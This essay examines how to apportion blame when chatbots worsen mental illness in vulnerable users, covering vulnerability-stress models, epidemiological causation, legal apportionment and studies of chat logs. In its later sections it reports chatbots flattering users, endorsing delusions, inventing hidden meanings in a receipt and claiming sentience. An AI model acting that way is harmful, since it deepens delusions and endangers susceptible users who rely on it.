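# Amplifying an existing vulnerability and causing harm: how to assign blame when AI systems hurt susceptible users

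## What vulnerability, trigger and amplifier mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots every week, for work and homework but also to talk about loneliness, illness and despair. Some users have suffered serious harm after long use, including psychosis, mania and suicide, and families have sued, alleging that the product contributed. Some of those users were already ill, isolated or suicidal when they began, and much of the argument over blame is about that fact. A product that makes a sick person sicker has harmed that person, even if the illness came first and may seem to be the cause of the damage.

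OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about half a million people (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026, *Characterizing the spiral*). The figure counts everyone who shows such signs while using ChatGPT, however many of them it made worse, and any population of 800 million includes many people in the middle of an episode.

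Ruth, an invented example, has bipolar disorder, an illness of recurring depression and mania. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, with little sleep, poor judgement and sometimes delusions. Medication and regular hours have kept her well for four years. One spring she starts using a chatbot at night to work on a business idea. The sessions run until two in the morning, then until four, and the chatbot keeps praising the idea. By the third week she is sleeping four hours a night. In the fifth week she is manic, has spent her savings and is in hospital.

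The chatbot did not give her bipolar disorder, but it may have started this episode or worsened one that was coming anyway. It may also have been only how she spent nights when she was already losing sleep. The story as told fits all three possibilities.

### Vulnerability, stress and a threshold

Psychiatrists usually approach such cases with the diathesis-stress model. A diathesis is a lasting vulnerability to a disorder that comes from genes, early experience, illness or circumstances. In this model, a disorder appears when vulnerability and stress together pass a threshold.

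Much of the thinking goes back to an address on schizophrenia by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl (1962), in *Schizotaxia, Schizotypy, Schizophrenia*, proposed that some people inherit a defect in the working of their nerve cells, that nobody develops schizophrenia without it, and that most people who have it stay well. He compared them to men whose genes give them high uric acid but who never get gout. The defect is necessary for the illness and not sufficient. Meehl was careful about how little follows from that. A necessary condition need not be the largest influence on a patient's symptoms, and a treatment aimed at something else entirely may still change the course of the illness. (He also gave a large part to ambivalent and hostile mothers, a theory that psychiatry has since dropped.)

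Meehl's best illustration is a society obsessed with fine distinctions of colour, where misusing a colour word is taboo and mothers are ashamed of a child who is slow to learn colours. Some colour-blind people in that society break down. He concluded that the gene for colour blindness is what is basically the matter with them, because it explains why one person fell ill and a neighbour did not. But the society explains why some colour-blind people there break down when those elsewhere do not. Both explanations are correct, so anyone who blames the gene or the society has to say which comparison they are making. In Ruth's case, comparing her with other users points to her illness, but comparing her spring with how it would have gone without the chatbot may point to the chatbot.

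Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring gave the model its general form in 1977. In their version everyone carries some degree of vulnerability, and an episode begins when stress exceeds what the person can adapt to. The episode passes, and the vulnerability stays. A simple formula captures the idea:

V + S ≥ T

Here V is the person's vulnerability, S the stress acting on them at the time, and T the threshold at which an episode begins. Suppose Ruth's vulnerability is 6, the ordinary stress of her life is 2 and the threshold is 10. Her total is 8, so she is well. If the late nights add 3, her total reaches 11 and she becomes manic. A friend with the same ordinary stress but a vulnerability of 1 could keep the same hours with the same chatbot and reach only 6. The units are made up. Nobody can measure vulnerability and stress on a common scale, so the formula is useful only for keeping the reasoning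 clear.

Adding V to S implies that enough stress would make anybody ill. Meehl's theory implies the opposite for schizophrenia, since no upbringing or amount of stress will produce it without the inherited defect. Multiplying fits his theory better, because if the condition for illness is V × S ≥ T, a person whose V is zero never reaches the threshold. The difference matters when a user with no psychiatric history becomes psychotic. If multiplication is right, that user had a vulnerability nobody had noticed, but if addition is right, long enough exposure might cause psychosis in an ordinary person.

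There are also several ways to become ill, as the philosophical paper *On the Brink of Disaster* emphasises, though the formula suggests only one. Ruth could cross the threshold after one terrible week, after months of sleeping slightly too little, or because she stopped her medication.

### Refinements to the model

In 1991 the psychologists Scott Monroe and Anne Simons raised two difficulties for theories of this type, and both bear on chatbots. The first was that the theories were vague about the stress, when they ought to name the particular circumstances that are supposed to act on a particular vulnerability. "Five weeks of chatbot use" is too vague because it combines several things that might matter. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025), Hudon and Stip, who apply Zubin and Spring's model to chatbots, list lost sleep, emotional arousal,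 and withdrawal from the people who might have contradicted the user. They suggest that researchers measure exposure much as they would a dose, by hours per day or by how often someone uses the chatbot at night, and test whether the effect grows with vulnerability. Most of this work has yet to be done. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on psychosis and chatbots, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

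The other difficulty is that V and S are not independent, because vulnerability shapes a person's life, including the stress in it. The problem is acute in bipolar disorder, since mania reduces the need for sleep and fills people with plans. If Ruth's episode began before her first late night, the late nights were an early symptom, and she happened to be using the chatbot at the time. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily and that the heavy use then makes the condition worse. On that account, the late nights are both a symptom and a cause. Chat logs can help because they show when the sessions lengthened and how the user's beliefs changed between them, but someone would still need to know when Ruth's sleep began to shorten.

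Thresholds can also change through sensitization, or "kindling", in which each episode lowers the threshold for the next. The term comes from animal experiments in which a weak electrical stimulus to the brain, harmless at first, caused seizures after many repetitions. The psychiatrist Robert Post applied the idea to mood disorders. Suppose each episode lowers Ruth's threshold by 1. It is 9 after this episode and 8 after another, the level her ordinary stress already reaches. From then on she can become manic without a chatbot or any unusual strain. If kindling is real, the harm of an episode that a chatbot sets off includes part of the risk of later ones, and someone with many past episodes may be so near the threshold that almost anything would have set off the next. Studies of kindling in bipolar disorder have had mixed results, so the idea should carry limited weight in any actual case.

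Jay Belsky and Michael Pluess argued in 2009 that some of the people whom psychologists call vulnerable are more responsive to their surroundings in general, for better and for worse. They called this differential susceptibility. Like the older diathesis-stress model, it predicts that vulnerable people do worse than others in bad environments. In a kind environment, the diathesis-stress model predicts that they do about as well as anyone else, while differential susceptibility predicts that they do better, because they gain more from support. Belsky and Pluess drew largely on studies of children and parenting, so applying their idea to adults using chatbots is a guess.

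If this guess is right, and some vulnerable people also stand to gain the most from patient, well-designed support at a difficult hour, then protecting them by keeping them away from the product would also deprive them of that support. It would then matter a good deal whether one compares Ruth's chatbot with no chatbot or with a safer one that would have suggested she go to bed.

### Four roles for a chatbot

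News coverage tends to put all of this under the heading "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a finer sorting in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026), a paper in The Lancet Digital Health that Torous's group, the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, lists among its work. Flathers is a software engineer, Roux has lived with schizophrenia and Torous is a psychiatrist. They classify cases by what the chatbot did:

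- A catalyst brings on new symptoms in a person who was previously healthy. Ruth's chatbot cannot be one, because she already had a diagnosis.
- An amplifier worsens psychiatric symptoms that a person already has.
- A coauthor takes part in developing a harmful story. Ruth's chatbot would be a coauthor if, over several weeks, its replies had helped turn a vague idea into a detailed plan to stake her savings. Torous's own example is the man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged him.
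- An object is what the delusion is about. Ruth might come to believe that the chatbot is conscious and has chosen her.

One chatbot can fill several of these roles for the same person. The object role is the easiest to mistake for a cause. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous describes someone in the early stages of schizophrenia who begins to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the person would probably still develop schizophrenia. The delusion formed around the chatbot, as earlier delusions formed around the radio and the television.

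Torous's example of an amplifier is close to Ruth's case. A patient is managing an established illness well, then starts a make-believe romance with a chatbot that keeps them up all night, and they see fewer people. The label is a little loose here because the patient was well when the chatting began, so if an episode followed, something started it. Barnett and Gotlib noted the same ambiguity in depression research long ago. When people enter a study with different levels of symptoms, it may be unclear whether a factor predicts the onset of depression, its worsening or its remission.

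A trigger is an exposure that starts an episode. An amplifier is an exposure that makes an existing condition or episode more severe, longer or more dangerous. In the first version of Ruth's numbers, she would have stayed at 8 without the chatbot, so it triggered the episode and also amplified her underlying illness. Now suppose that her father died that spring and grief alone took her to 12, so she would have become manic even without the chatbot. The chatbot's 3 points bring her to 15. If severity rises with the distance above the threshold, the chatbot amplified the episode but did not trigger it.

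The catalyst role is the hardest to establish. Augustin and colleagues conclude in their review that no reported case has yet shown that a chatbot caused a delusion to develop. Torous thinks the role is very rare, and warns that press reports may leave out a family history of psychosis. Even the new-onset case that Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published involved a patient who was short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) reports that amplifier was the most common rating in hospital records at Vanderbilt University. Augustin and colleagues also say that the amplifier and catalyst roles may involve different weaknesses. People with psychotic illness tend to jump to conclusions and to see intentions where there are none, and a chatbot's agreement may reinforce both habits. In a previously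 healthy user, the relevant weakness may be ordinary confirmation bias, or the openness to influence that draws people into cults. Nearly everyone has these traits to some degree, so they are vulnerabilities in a much looser sense.

### Causing harm, owing damages and deserving blame

Calling something an "amplifier" describes its causal role, not whether anyone is to blame. If a newborn baby had kept Ruth awake that spring, the baby would have amplified her illness without being at fault. Or suppose her employer had moved her to night shifts. That would have been an unlucky decision if the employer knew nothing of her illness, but bad behavior if the employer knew, had a doctor's letter on file and did it anyway to save on overtime. The effect on her sleep could be the same in all of these cases. Blame depends on what someone knew, what they could have found out, and how easily they could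 have acted differently.

The same questions apply to the people who build and sell a chatbot. The model itself is not a candidate for blame here. One question concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement, so the tendency may be an unintended by-product of training. Blame depends partly on whether the company knew of the tendency and could have reduced it, and calling the chatbot an "amplifier" doesn't settle either point. Olisaeloka and colleagues similarly argue that chatbots are not inherently harmful, but that certain combinations of vulnerable user, heavy use and design create risks a developer can foresee.

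A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In the first version of Ruth's story, the chatbot is a but-for cause of her mania. In the version with her father's death it is not, though it may still be a but-for cause of the extra severity. General causation concerns whether an exposure can cause a given harm at all, and specific causation concerns whether it did so in a particular person. Good evidence that lost sleep can set off mania would help establish general causation, but would leave open whether lost sleep set off Ruth's mania.

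Legal liability is a duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm under a particular legal system. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone owed that care. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for injuries from defective products, in some cases even when they were careful. Under the eggshell rule, a wrongdoer pays for the full harm even if a sturdier person would have suffered less, so a victim's frailty is not automatically a defence.

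Moral blame does not exactly match any of these. A careful manufacturer may owe damages for a defect it could not have discovered, yet deserve little blame. A company that ignored warnings from its own staff may deserve considerable blame and still win in court because Ruth cannot prove specific causation. It would deserve some blame even if, by luck, none of its users had fallen ill. Ruth's own share is also hard to determine. In the first week she could have closed the laptop and gone to bed, and she knew that sleep mattered to her health. By the fourth week, the episode was impairing the judgement she needed to make that decision.

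## How to count causes that act together

Ruth's mania is hard to divide into a share from her illness and a share from the chatbot, because causes that act together can't be separated like each guest's dishes on a restaurant bill. In the first version of her story, the combination of her vulnerability, her ordinary stress and the late nights took her just past the threshold. If any one of these had been absent, she would have stayed well. Each is therefore a but-for cause of the whole episode, and no set of percentages that adds up to 100 can express that.

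### Component causes

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman gave the standard account of how causes combine in *Causes* (1976), which set out to connect philosophical ideas of causation with the quantities that epidemiologists measure. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together make a disease inevitable, and would not do so if any were missing. Each condition is a component cause. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie with a slice for each component, and the disease begins when the last slice is in place. A disease can have several such pies. The late nights complete one for Ruth's mania. In the version where her father dies, grief completes another pie that does not include the chatbot.

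People tend to call the last slice added "the cause". *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) compares this to crediting a light switch with turning on the light and forgetting the wiring. The chatbot came last in Ruth's case, but that makes it no more or less a cause than an illness she had had for years.

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is the usual example of a harm that is wholly genetic and wholly dietary. People with PKU inherit a fault in the enzyme that processes phenylalanine, a component of protein in food. *Phenylketonuria in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes how phenylalanine builds up in the blood and brain of an untreated child, causing profound intellectual disability and epilepsy. A diet low in phenylalanine can prevent this if it starts early enough. Every child harmed by PKU has the faulty gene and ate too much phenylalanine. Without the gene, the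 same food would have been harmless, and on a different diet the gene would have done little damage, so 100% of the disability is due to genes and 100% is due to diet.

The gene's apparent importance also depends on what people in the population eat. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, point out that if a whole population ate little phenylalanine, the share of intellectual disability attributable to the gene would fall towards zero, even though the gene would be as common as before.

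The shares of a disease attributed to different causes need not add up to 100%, as a dispute about cancer shows. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied by adding up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and found much less than 40% left over. Many scientists thought the estimate was too high, but Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious. If a cancer needed both tobacco and a workplace chemical, it counts toward both percentages, so the percentages can add up to any total.

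Arguing that chatbots can explain little of bipolar disorder because it is mostly genetic would be the same kind of mistake. Heritability measures how much of the variation within a population goes with genetic differences. As *Epidemiology in a changing world* recounts, the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed in 1974 that heritability figures do not carry over to a population with different genes or surroundings. We therefore can't use a figure from before chatbots existed to judge how much harm chatbots can do.

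### Sums and products

Epidemiologists can't observe which pie was completed in a single patient, so they compare groups. Their basic tool is the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For two causes, A and B, they commonly predict the risk for people who have both in one of two ways. R₀ is the risk with neither cause, R(A) is the risk with only A, and R(B) is the risk with only B.

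If the causes combine additively, the extra risks add up:

R(A and B) = R(A) + R(B) − R₀

If they combine multiplicatively, the relative risks multiply:

R(A and B) ÷ R₀ = [R(A) ÷ R₀] × [R(B) ÷ R₀]

Two causes interact on the additive scale when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and on the multiplicative scale when it differs from the product. They can easily show one kind of interaction without the other, so saying that they "interact" means little without naming the scale.

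The classic figures come from Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman, who in 1979 compared American insulation workers with men who had not worked with asbestos. VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University) reproduces their lung cancer death rates in its teaching material. Per 100,000 men per year, the rate was 11 for men who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 58 for non-smoking asbestos workers, 123 for smokers who had not worked with asbestos, and 602 for asbestos workers who smoked. Relative to the first group, these rates are about 1, 5, 11 and 53. Adding the two separate effects would give about 15 for the men with both exposures, and multiplying them would give about 57.

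*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review of the evidence, breaks the 53 into 1 for the background risk, 4 for asbestos, 10 for smoking and 38 that appears only when both are present. The reviewers say that nobody can divide the 38 between asbestos and tobacco, because the two interact. For instance, asbestos fibres may carry the carcinogens in smoke into cells, and smoke makes it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres. On these figures, about 80% of the lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers who smoked would not have happened without asbestos, and about 90% would not have happened without smoking.

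Not all later studies have found such a large combined effect. In the cohort studies that *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pooled, the relative risks were 2.7 for asbestos, 6.4 for smoking and 8.9 for both. That is slightly above the 8.1 expected if the excess risks add, and about half the 17.3 expected if the relative risks multiply. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* used case-control studies and found that the figures for men were consistent with multiplication. In most of the evidence, the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. Researchers still dispute how much greater, after decades of studying an outcome as easy to count as death from lung cancer, so a precise figure for chatbots and mania is unlikely soon.

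The threshold formula adds each person's vulnerability to their stress, but it still produces interaction between groups. For example, the same late nights trigger mania in Ruth but leave her less vulnerable friend well.

### A worked example

All the risks in this example are invented, and nobody has measured them for any chatbot. Suppose that, out of every 10,000 people, the following numbers have an episode of psychosis or mania within a year:

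| | No chatbot | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy people | 1 | 2 |
| Vulnerable people | 100 | 300 |

We also assume that the chatbot causes the differences between the columns. In real data, those differences might only reflect what kind of person becomes a heavy user. Ronald Fisher raised a similar doubt about smokers, and Jerome Cornfield answered it.

Among 10,000 vulnerable users, 300 fall ill. Without the chatbot 100 would have, so 200 of the 300 cases, or 67%, would be absent. This is the excess fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that exceeds the number expected without the exposure. It follows directly from the relative risk (RR):

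excess fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 67%

With the chatbot but without the vulnerability, only 2 of the 10,000 people would have fallen ill, so 298 of the 300 cases, or 99%, would not have occurred. The two percentages add up to 166% because most of the cases needed both causes and so are counted twice. Splitting the 300 cases as the reviewers split the asbestos figure gives 1 from background risk, 1 from the chatbot alone, 99 from the vulnerability alone and 199 from the combination.

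Next, suppose that a million people use this chatbot heavily and that 5% of them are vulnerable. The 50,000 vulnerable users have 1,500 episodes instead of the 500 they would have had without the chatbot, an excess of 1,000. The 950,000 sturdy users have 190 instead of 95, an excess of 95. The vulnerable 5% therefore have about 91% of the 1,095 excess cases, and a safeguard that worked only for them could in principle prevent nine tenths of the harm. The chatbot adds 200 episodes per 10,000 vulnerable users and 1 per 10,000 sturdy ones, a difference that the relative risks of 3 and 2 barely reflect.

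A psychiatrist who saw all the patients would find that 89% had been vulnerable beforehand. This wouldn't show that the illness was to blame, because 84% of patients would have been vulnerable if the chatbot had never existed. Both proportions are high because vulnerable people account for most cases of psychosis and mania in any population. A psychiatric history in nearly every reported case is therefore weak evidence about whether the chatbot contributed.

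The total also depends on how many users are vulnerable. If only 1% of the million were, the excess would fall from 1,095 cases to 299, even though the chatbot behaved the same way. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of any component cause depends on the prevalence of the causes it acts with. A trial that recruited mostly healthy adults could therefore find very little harm from a product that causes a great deal among the public.

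### The "relative risk above 2" shortcut

A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. American courts have often turned this into a rule about relative risk. If an exposure more than doubles the risk, more than half of the cases among exposed people are excess cases, so courts reason that the exposure probably caused any given exposed person's case.

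A federal court in California applied the rule in Cook v. United States (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, from a legal blog that generally takes the defendants' side, lists the case among decisions for and against the rule. Tortini quotes the 1994 edition of the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, a handbook for federal judges, which put the threshold at "a relative risk greater than 2.0". Tortini also reports that a federal appeals court held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling. Another appeals court rejected a "doubling dose" analysis in 1999, in the litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

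In the worked example, the rule favors the user with a psychiatric history, though most people would probably expect that history to weaken the claim. A vulnerable user who fell ill has a relative risk of 3 and an excess fraction of 67%, which is enough to win on this point, while a previously healthy user has a relative risk of exactly 2 and an excess fraction of 50%, and narrowly loses.

A deeper problem is that the rule treats the excess fraction as if it were the probability of causation, the chance that the exposure played a part in a particular person's illness. Greenland and Robins showed that these can be very different. They imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six cancers and had nothing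 to do with the other 18. Or it may have aged everyone's bone marrow by five years, so that all 24 fell ill five years early, including six who would otherwise have fallen ill just after the 20 years ended. In that case, the radiation harmed all 24. The counts are the same under both explanations, and a larger study would not distinguish them.

Using the excess fraction as the probability of causation is therefore biased against plaintiffs. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls this one of the most common errors expert witnesses make and says it has entered precedents and legislation.

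The objection matters a good deal for mental illness, because one of the more likely things a chatbot might do is bring forward an episode that was coming anyway. Suppose that a group of patients would all have become manic within the next two years, and that heavy chatbot use makes each of them manic six months early. A study that counts cases at the end of the two years will find a relative risk of 1 and an excess fraction of zero, although every patient lost six months of health. Counting only episodes would also miss the effect of a chatbot that was purely an amplifier, since the number of episodes would not change.

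Chatbots may also prevent episodes in some users, which would hide still more of the episodes they cause. If a chatbot sets off 250 episodes and prevents 50 others, the net excess in a study would be 200.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) partly defends the shortcut by arguing that researchers can measure relative risk within particular periods after the first exposure. That helps when the harm arrives in a burst, as with a reaction to a vaccine, and the judge in Cook did speak of cases with a particular delay. It helps much less when an exposure makes many people ill earlier by varying amounts. Poole's *How many are affected* (2010) describes an imaginary study with perfect data in which 100 exposed people lose a total of 20 years free of liver cancer. No analysis of the group can show whether, for example, five of them lost four years each, four lost five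 years, or three lost nearly seven.

So a relative risk above 2, from a sound study of people like the plaintiff, is good evidence that the exposure contributed, but a relative risk below 2 does little to show that it didn't. Some courts outside this tradition seem to have agreed. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that civil courts have treated a relative risk of only 1.1 as enough to show that asbestos materially contributed to a lung cancer.

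### Ways to split a joint effect

Sometimes a person has to put a number on each party's share anyway, for example when several companies may owe money for one injury, and the law has its own rules for dividing it. In the worked example, the only difficulty is how to divide the 199 cases that come from the combination. Greenland and Robins suggest assigning each party the cases that belong to it alone plus some proportion of the joint ones, and they say that choosing the proportion is a legal problem, not a scientific one. When they wrote, American courts usually made asbestos companies pay in full for lung cancer in smokers, which amounts to assigning the whole joint effect to asbestos.

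A more elaborate method uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. It treats the causes as arriving one at a time and credits each with the cases it adds. If the chatbot arrives first, it adds 1 case and the vulnerability then adds 298. If the vulnerability arrives first, it adds 99 and the chatbot then adds 200. Each cause's Shapley value is its average over the possible orders, which is 100.5 cases for the chatbot and 198.5 for the vulnerability. With only two causes, this is the same as splitting the joint effect equally between them.

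The table divides the 299 cases above the background risk by five different rules.

| Rule | Chatbot | Vulnerability | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect all to the chatbot | 67% | 33% | The vulnerability was there already, so the chatbot answers for everything it added |
| Joint effect all to the vulnerability | 0.3% | 99.7% | Chatbot use is the normal state of affairs, and only the user's reaction is unusual |
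| In proportion to what each does alone | 1% | 99% | A cause matters as much in combination as it does by itself |
| Shapley value | 34% | 66% | Neither cause has priority, and differences in risk are the right measure |
| Shapley value, using ratios of risk | 16% | 84% | Neither cause has priority, and multiples of risk are the right measure |

The chatbot's share ranges from almost nothing to two thirds, although everyone using the table agrees about the facts. Even the Shapley value gives two answers, because tripling a risk seems modest beside a vulnerability that multiplies it a hundredfold. Its shares also depend on how finely the causes are divided. *The causal pie model* discusses Rothman's example of a lit house, which needs a bulb, wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Because all five are necessary, Shapley's method gives each a fifth. If someone counts the bulb and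 the switch as one fitting, each of the four parts gets a quarter.

The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey have made the best case for using the method in law. In *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013), they let a judge attach weights to the parties, so that a division can reflect how badly each behaved as well as what each caused. They also prove the converse, that any division no group of wrongdoers could object to implies some set of weights. With the invented figures, a judge who split the loss equally would be putting about three quarters of the joint effect on the chatbot, perhaps without realising it. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, match this approach to the American Law Institute's two steps for apportioning damages, first by causation and then by responsibility.

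The weights are useful because they make the moral judgement visible, but someone still has to make that judgement. These papers also divide losses among wrongdoers, and bipolar disorder is not a wrongdoer. Assigning 66% of the loss to the illness would in practice leave Ruth to bear two thirds of it herself, and the risk calculation doesn't justify that.

### The comparison condition

Every figure so far has compared heavy chatbot use with no chatbot. The alternative used to judge a product's effect is called the comparison condition, and other choices are just as reasonable but lead to different results. The table keeps the risk for vulnerable users at 300 per 10,000 and changes only the comparison condition, again with invented figures.

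| Compared with | Risk per 10,000 | Excess cases | Excess fraction | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 200 | 67% | 3 |
| A safer chatbot that still does some harm | 150 | 150 | 50% | 2 |
| A supportive chatbot that lowers the risk | 80 | 220 | 73% | 3.75 |
| A rival chatbot that is just as risky | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

The choice of comparison determines whether the same product passes the courts' threshold, and it should depend on what the person asking wants to know. Someone deciding whether the product should exist should compare it with having no chatbot, and count any benefits too. For a complaint about design, the right comparison is with a chatbot the company could have built, such as one that suggested at two in the morning that Ruth go to bed. If a good design would have left vulnerable users better off than having no chatbot, comparing the product with no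 chatbot understates how much worse off the company's choices left them.

The last row needs the most care, because a company might argue that Ruth would otherwise have used a competitor's product with the same result. If that is true, the company's chatbot was not a but-for cause of her mania. But the competitor could argue the same, and then neither company would be answerable for the 200 extra cases they caused between them. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply Shapley's method to harms like this, where more than one wrongdoer would have been enough. The method assigns half the harm to each of two identical companies, because each adds the full harm when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second.

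The vulnerability's share of the harm also depends on the comparison condition. The 99% in the worked example comes from comparing vulnerable users with sturdy ones, but nobody could have made Ruth sturdy. Better treatment, or a friend who noticed the late nights, might have lowered her risk from 300 to a figure still well above 2. In that case, changes in her care could have prevented less than 99% of the harm, possibly much less.

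## Whether chatbots merely reflect their users

The worked example assumed that heavy chatbot use causes extra episodes, which a sceptic could dispute. According to the reflection claim, a model only returns what the user brought and so adds no harm of its own. If that is right, Ruth's chatbot did not contribute to her illness, and there is no blame to divide.

The claim has some support. A model computes each reply from the text it receives, and in a private conversation the user picks the subject, sets the tone and decides whether to continue. Most users also come to no harm. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that found fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. When a product harms only a few of its users, it is natural to look for the explanation in those few.

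People have also built delusions out of the technology around them, and few people would blame radio makers for delusions about radio. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one version through invisible wires running to the bed. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe the same pattern in later delusions about websites, satellites and messaging apps.

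Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A delusional user whose chatbot agreed with them might therefore have held the belief just as firmly after a sensible answer, even if the transcript looks damning.

### Three claims in one

The word "reflect" covers at least three claims. The strongest is that the chatbot adds no content and only rephrases what the user wrote. Replies containing ideas that the user never supplied would refute this claim. An experiment could also refute it if different models produced very different replies to the same words from the same user, since those differences would have to come from the models.

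A more modest claim is that the chatbot adds content but does not change what the user believes. On this view, Ruth's chatbot could write ten pages about her business while her rising mood alone changed her beliefs. The best test would randomly assign people to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot and compare their beliefs afterwards. Trying to produce delusions this way would be unethical, so researchers look for weaker evidence by testing whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later messages after accounting for the user's earlier ones.

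The most cautious claim is that chatbots change beliefs, but only in people who would have worsened anyway. Evidence that similar people do better with no chatbot, or with a safer one, would refute it. The claim clears the chatbot of blame only if these users would have become just as ill, just as soon, without the chatbot, because one that worsens an episode or makes it start sooner still does harm.

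### How a conversation can feed on itself

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that her idea could change a whole industry. Her message joins the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce a reply. According to *Technological folie à deux*, this includes the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions and sometimes stored notes about the user.

The chatbot's replies tend to match Ruth's style. In 1,319 conversations that Augustin and colleagues cite, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used in ChatGPT, adapted to the user's style mostly at the first message, while users drifted towards the model's style gradually. The replies also tend to agree with her, because training on people's ratings favours agreement. Augustin and colleagues cite evidence that this tendency is stronger when users write in the first person and sound certain, so Ruth gets more agreement by saying she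 is sure than by asking what could go wrong.

The praise also becomes part of the context. The model's next reply continues a conversation in which the assistant has already called the idea brilliant, so more praise is likely. Meanwhile, Ruth has read what looks like a second opinion. People overestimate the accuracy of chatbots, and longer explanations make them more confident even when the answers are no better. Her next message is a little more certain than her last, and the cycle repeats.

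*Technological folie à deux* calls this process bidirectional belief amplification and illustrates it with a simulation. A simulated user mentions that colleagues did not invite them to lunch and wonders whether this was deliberate. A separate model scored both the user and the chatbot as increasingly paranoid over the conversation. The simulation shows that this feedback loop can occur, but the researchers gave the simulated user biases that help produce it.

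Augustin, with two colleagues at King's College London, has proposed a fuller account called the "amplification spiral", a term that comes from people who had experienced one. In this account, the chatbot matches the user's words and sentence structure (linguistic alignment), produces new material from the user's own history and ideas (hyperpersonalized generation), and gives approval without any check against reality (sycophancy). In one case reported in the press, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then added its own specifics to his suspicion by claiming to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil.

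That is also where the comparison with radio is weakest. A broadcast is the same for every listener, so a patient who hears a personal message in it has to supply the message. Augustin and colleagues call the spiral a hypothesis. There is evidence for each of its three parts, but none yet that they combine to produce delusions.

### What the chatbots added

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of real conversations. The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey the researchers had advertised, some came through the Human Line Project (a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them), and journalists referred others. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, could not be processed or had no apparent sign of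 delusions.

Everyone in the sample had therefore already come to harm, and every log already contained delusions. Researchers can use such a sample to study what happens in these conversations, but not to learn how often they occur or whether people who stay well receive similar replies. The sample is also lopsided, since nearly half of its 391,562 messages came from two people's logs. Most of the messages that the researchers could match to a model involved GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made that model excessively sycophantic.

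The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did. A language model applied the codes to every message, and human raters checked a sample of 560. The table shows some of the results for chatbot messages, averaged across participants, and the outcome of the human check.

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
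|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied or claimed that the chatbot was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |

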